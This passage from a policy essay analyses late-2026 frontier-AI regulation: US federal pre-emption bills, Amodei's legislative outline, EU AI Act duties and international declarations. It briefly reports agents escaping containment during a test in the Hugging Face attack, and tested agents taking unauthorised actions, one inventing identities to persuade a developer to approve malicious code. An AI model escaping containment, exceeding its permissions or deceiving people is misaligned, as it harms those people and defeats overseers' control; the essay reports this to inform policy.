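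Later proposals have combined pre-emption of state laws with federal duties. On 23 July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had defended European regulation a year earlier, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the bill would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under a uniform national standard.

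This might be a good bargain for safety advocates. Two of the three states require no audits, and a federal regulator could have more money and expertise than an emergency management agency. The danger depends on whether the federal standard is a floor or a ceiling. With a floor, Illinois could keep any stricter rules and California could add new ones. A ceiling would stop the states from responding if the federal rules turned out to be weak, and Congress is usually slower than a state legislature to correct a mistake.

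An industry draft from October looks much worse for safety advocates. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says it would have pre-empted certain state laws and kept the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. He also complained, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams, that it was the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted.

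The November midterm elections probably made pre-emption without strong federal rules less likely. Common Dreams called the result a "landslide Blue Tsunami" for the Democrats, but in a donation appeal that gave no seat count. Democratic gains wouldn't rule out pre-emption, since a Democrat co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Trump can veto a strong federal law until January 2029.

### Amodei's outline

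On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for federal legislation that goes well beyond any of the four sets of rules. As Common Dreams describes it, companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access", and companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before going further.

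The most unusual proposal is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. The wait would limit how fast one generation could follow another:

365 ÷ 60 ≈ 6 generations a year

365 ÷ 90 ≈ 4 generations a year

The proposed waits would make little difference to a company that releases a major model twice a year. They would matter if AI systems learned to build their successors in a few weeks, which is what worries Amodei. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the waits are still too short, and four to six generations a year could indeed mean very rapid progress. Neither the EU nor any of the three states has a comparable limit.

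Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raise the more basic objection that nobody can reliably tell which models will become dangerous, so approving individual models would give risky companies an official endorsement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

Amodei says he will make this legislation one of his top priorities, and that states should stay "largely free to adopt stronger protections". Bullock agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them, because it supported the October draft. Anthropic also backed SB 53, so its record is more mixed than he suggests. A fair test is whether it supports a specific bill with these provisions and opposes one that would pre-empt state laws without including them.

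### Whether European and state work compete

The two kinds of law overlap, so each is worth less when the other works. Suppose the state laws would prevent 10 units of risk on their own and the EU duties would also prevent 10, but 6 of these are the same. The EU duties then add 4 while the state laws last. If there is a 30 per cent chance that Congress removes the state laws and puts nothing in their place, the expected addition is

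0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8

EU law is therefore worth more as insurance than a simple comparison with SB 53 suggests. But the same administration could pre-empt the states and also frighten the Commission out of enforcing the Act. If that halved the value of the EU duties whenever the state laws disappeared, the figure would be

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3

The insurance is still worth having, though it helps least when the federal government is most hostile. A strong federal law would reduce its value further.

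In practice, the laws mostly reinforce each other. A company that has prepared one safety framework can adapt it for the next jurisdiction with little extra work, as OpenAI did for the EU and California. The AI Office can compare what a company tells it in confidence with what the company has published in California, where a materially false statement about catastrophic risk is a violation. A company that has to report a breach to New York within 72 hours has little reason to delay its report to Brussels.

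State and EU work compete for people. An advocate who wants a new duty on American developers should usually start with a state. California passed SB 53 within a single year, and Illinois restored the audit requirement a little over three months after New York dropped it. In Brussels, the advocate would first need the Commission to propose a law. Someone who can test models or assess a company's safety case may be more useful in Brussels, because the AI Office already has the power to demand access and no state does.

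Advocates can also urge California and the EU to adopt specific rules from each other. California could follow the EU in requiring reports of serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody has been hurt, and the EU could copy California's rule on models that companies use only internally. The attack on Hugging Face is enough to justify the change in California, so its sponsor needn't mention Europe.

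## The search for an international agreement

No American state can regulate a laboratory in Beijing, and the EU can do so only if the laboratory sells its models in Europe. An international agreement could cover both American and Chinese developers, even for models they never sell. In the autumn of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, governments proposed several plans for international cooperation, but none of the texts they signed imposes a legal duty on developers.

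### Von der Leyen's offer to the laboratories

In her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned that new models would soon give adversaries unprecedented hacking abilities, and that models able to help build their own successors were also dangerous (Help Net Security, *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, 2026). She borrowed the phrase "pace the frontier" from Dario Amodei, who had called for a slowdown a few days earlier. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) describes her speech as support for a pause, but in the passages it quotes she asks only for slower development.

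Von der Leyen offered to invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to slow down. She also promised joint work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners on model evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security. This work may already be under way, since the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists it as something to "continue".

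She said the AI Act puts Europe in a position to shape global efforts against these risks. The Act gives the Commission access to safety documents and the power to test models, but it does not limit how fast a company may advance. A developer could release a much more capable model every month and still comply with Article 55, as long as it tested and secured each one.

The EU treaties forbid competitors from agreeing to limit technical development unless the agreement meets strict conditions, and the Commission enforces that ban. AI laboratories that jointly delay a model could therefore face a competition case in Brussels. Commission guidance on what they may agree to for safety reasons would probably help them more than a meeting.

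In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute said she disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed von der Leyen's directness about the risks, but he thought Brussels still lacked clear red lines and a plan for what to do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

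Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting with the laboratories. She promised initiatives on industrial AI by November, and her envoy presented a plan for several of the same industries on 30 November. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic discussed frontier risks with governments on 9 November, but French President Emmanuel Macron had called that meeting. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the list of participants included no official EU representatives.

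In late November, Uuk summarised a Financial Times report that Brussels was renewing its push for a global pact because the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. But American presidents negotiate treaties, and Trump remains in office until January 2029. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax".

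### Statements from Helsinki, Oslo and Paris

Five days after the speech, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on the margins of the UN General Assembly. Its signatories ask companies for testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

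Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Two of them are Finnish and one is von der Leyen, so reports that 22 countries signed are wrong. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but only eight of the EU's 27 members. France, Italy and Poland are missing from the list, as are the United States, China and Britain.

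Stubb wants the United States and China to join, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but left the form open because some governments distrust the UN. Støre sees the G7 and G20 as more focused places to advance the talks. The two organisers chose not to ask for slower development, so von der Leyen went further on that point in her speech than in the statement she signed.

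Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement isn't binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. Testing before deployment would also not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during a test. Rules on containing models during testing would address that problem more directly.

Macron's meeting had about 50 participants, including US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the leaders of eight other countries. France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part but did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI, but that Google and Meta did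 not. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) reports that Hugging Face and the safety organisation SaferAI signed.

The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build mechanisms to interrupt them. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the evaluations will concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice covers all of these risks, plus manipulation. The Paris Call therefore adds little for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, which had already signed the Code. Its main addition is a common public repository for evaluation results that aren't sensitive.

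Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. The Commission had dropped its own AI liability bill, so the Paris Call may revive the subject. But the French communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain plans to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could supervise models differently.

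### Red lines and non-proliferation

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for something stricter than the Finnish-Norwegian statement or the Paris Call, neither of which prohibits anything. The French safety organisation CeSIA, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched it in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent supporters, including Nobel laureates. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI behaviours and uses, with robust enforcement. Their examples include AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human approval. The call is a petition, so it binds nobody, and its deadline is only weeks away.

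In November 2026 the European Parliament called for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Parliament can't open such talks itself. The member states' governments authorise the EU's treaty negotiations, the Commission usually conducts them, and Parliament then approves or rejects the result.

The nuclear model also fits AI imperfectly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, while the other parties renounce such weapons, accept inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI treaty closely modelled on it would leave the United States and China with the most capable models and mostly bind countries that have no such models. Models are also harder to inspect than uranium because someone can copy their weights in hours, so an AI inspectorate would probably have to track chips and data centres.

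### The existing treaty and Washington's alternatives

A binding treaty on AI does exist. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have considerable freedom in how they apply this to private companies, and the treaty doesn't require anyone to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

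*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention, none of them from Africa or mainland East Asia. China therefore had no part in the negotiations. The United States signed under President Biden, but it isn't bound by the convention unless it ratifies, and the Trump administration has little reason to do that. The convention won broad support partly because it requires little of developers.

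The US government has preferred arrangements that it controls. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, it announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Talks alone don't oblige either government to restrain its developers, but these talks include the governments of both leading AI countries, unlike any of the other initiatives.

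On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It is also not international. Google and Meta joined the accord but did not join the Paris Call, so for some companies the host seems to matter at least as much as the content.

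| Initiative | Members | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian statement | Leaders of 20 countries and the Commission president | None | Launched September 2026; open to more leaders |
| Paris Call | 6 governments, 10 companies, civil-society groups | None | Signed November 2026; open to others |
| Red Lines call | More than 200 prominent supporters at launch | None | Seeks an agreement by the end of 2026 |
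| Parliament's call | European Parliament | None | Needs action by the Commission and governments |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it, in Europe and beyond | Binding on those countries | Open for signature since September 2024 |
| US-China dialogue | United States and China | None on developers | Announced September 2026 |
| White House accord | US president and 6 companies | None | Signed September 2026 |
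| AI Act's frontier duties | Developers that sell in the EU | Binding, with fines and removal from the market | Enforceable since August 2026 |

### Binding duties outside the EU

Any agreement would need governments that can make companies comply. Schwab and colleagues looked for such powers in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. As of 30 July 2026, 16 of the 20 had provisions that bear on general-purpose AI in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. However, only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law.

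Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Several have set up bodies to test models, but nearly all of those bodies lack the power to act on what they find. Existing prohibitions cover what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities mostly have to wait for harm before acting. The survey, a working paper, leaves out the United States and China, so it doesn't cover the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

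None of the other 19 jurisdictions in the sample had copied even the EU's duty to evaluate the most capable models, which is further evidence against a de jure Brussels effect. That could change, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample.

The gap also matters for Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board, which The Future Society and its partners want EU leaders to support. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which agrees on standards for the financial system and leaves its members to put them into law. If an AI board worked the same way, the EU could apply a testing standard through Article 55, but Canada would first have to pass a law.

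### What EU law would bring to the negotiations

The AI Act and the Code would give negotiators texts that companies have already used. Incident reporting is a good place to start. Research cited by Schwab and colleagues finds that the EU and California define reportable harms differently, and identifies the lack of any duty to report near misses as a gap. Governments could agree on one form and one list of incidents, based on the Code's deadlines, without first settling how much risk is acceptable. They should not copy the Act's reliance on market placement.

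The EU would also bring a working regulator. Chatham House, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, doubts that governments can coordinate while private companies hold the information about what models can do. The AI Office now receives some of this information through model reports and answers to the formal requests it began sending in August. The Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them. Such an arrangement with Canada and Britain would be a practical first step towards the joint evaluations von der Leyen promised.

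Joint testing would also carry risks. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that in July 2026 agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour. If one of the most experienced government testers can lose control of a test, new testers will need common containment rules before they get access to the same models.

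European involvement could also make Washington less willing to agree. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, acknowledged in the autumn that the US government opposes international regulation because it fears harm to innovation. An agreement that looked like the AI Act would be easy to attack on those grounds. Leicht thinks advocates have already made Americans more suspicious of treaties by presenting them as a way to constrain the United States. Bessent's participation in Macron's meeting suggests the administration will at least join such talks, though it didn't sign the result.

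The Act would restrict the Europeans too. Suppose the United States and China accepted common tests for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but rejected any duty to report incidents. The Commission could raise its own threshold to match, but it couldn't drop incident reporting unless Parliament and the Council amended the Act. Member states have even less freedom. Once the EU has common rules on a subject, its members generally can't sign their own treaties that affect those rules. France and Finland could sign the Paris Call because it is only a declaration. A binding treaty on testing frontier models would probably have to involve the EU institutions.

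### Speed, China and enforcement

Governments produced the 2026 declarations within four months of the Hugging Face attack. The Act's frontier duties began to apply more than four years after the Commission proposed the law, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year. A binding treaty would probably take at least as long, because each country has to ratify it after negotiations end. If AI systems soon learn to build their own successors, as Amodei fears, a new treaty may come too late. Article 55 has a large advantage because it is already in force.

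The EU has some power over Chinese developers, since those that sell in Europe must obey the Act, and the Commission sent its first requests for information to companies in Asia as well. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai haven't signed the Code, and the Act doesn't cover a model that a Chinese company uses only in China. China was one of 61 countries that signed the general declaration at the Paris summit of February 2025, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. However, it signed neither of the more specific texts of 2026. China's talks with the US look like the more promising way to influence it, and the EU isn't part of them.

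EU law is well ahead on enforcement, because the Commission can fine a developer or take its model off the market. It hasn't yet done either under the Act, perhaps partly because Europe is afraid of acting alone. According to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen and her commissioners hadn't decided by late September whether to tighten regulation, given the possible costs if other countries didn't follow. An agreement among Europe, Canada, Britain and Japan could lower those costs and make the Commission bolder, even without the United States or China.

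The worked example gives a rough idea of how ambitious a treaty has to be to deserve advocates' time. With the duties already in law, raising the chance of enforcement from 0.5 to 0.6 would add

1 × 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.5 × B = 0.035B

Suppose a worldwide agreement that also covered China and internal models would be worth 5B. Advocates would do equally well by raising its chance by

0.035B ÷ 5B = 0.007

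or 0.7 percentage points. That sounds easy, but a few people in Brussels may have no measurable influence on what Trump and Xi agree. They have a better chance with smaller pieces that would be useful with or without a treaty, such as a common incident form, containment rules for testers or an arrangement for sharing confidential test results with Canada and Britain.
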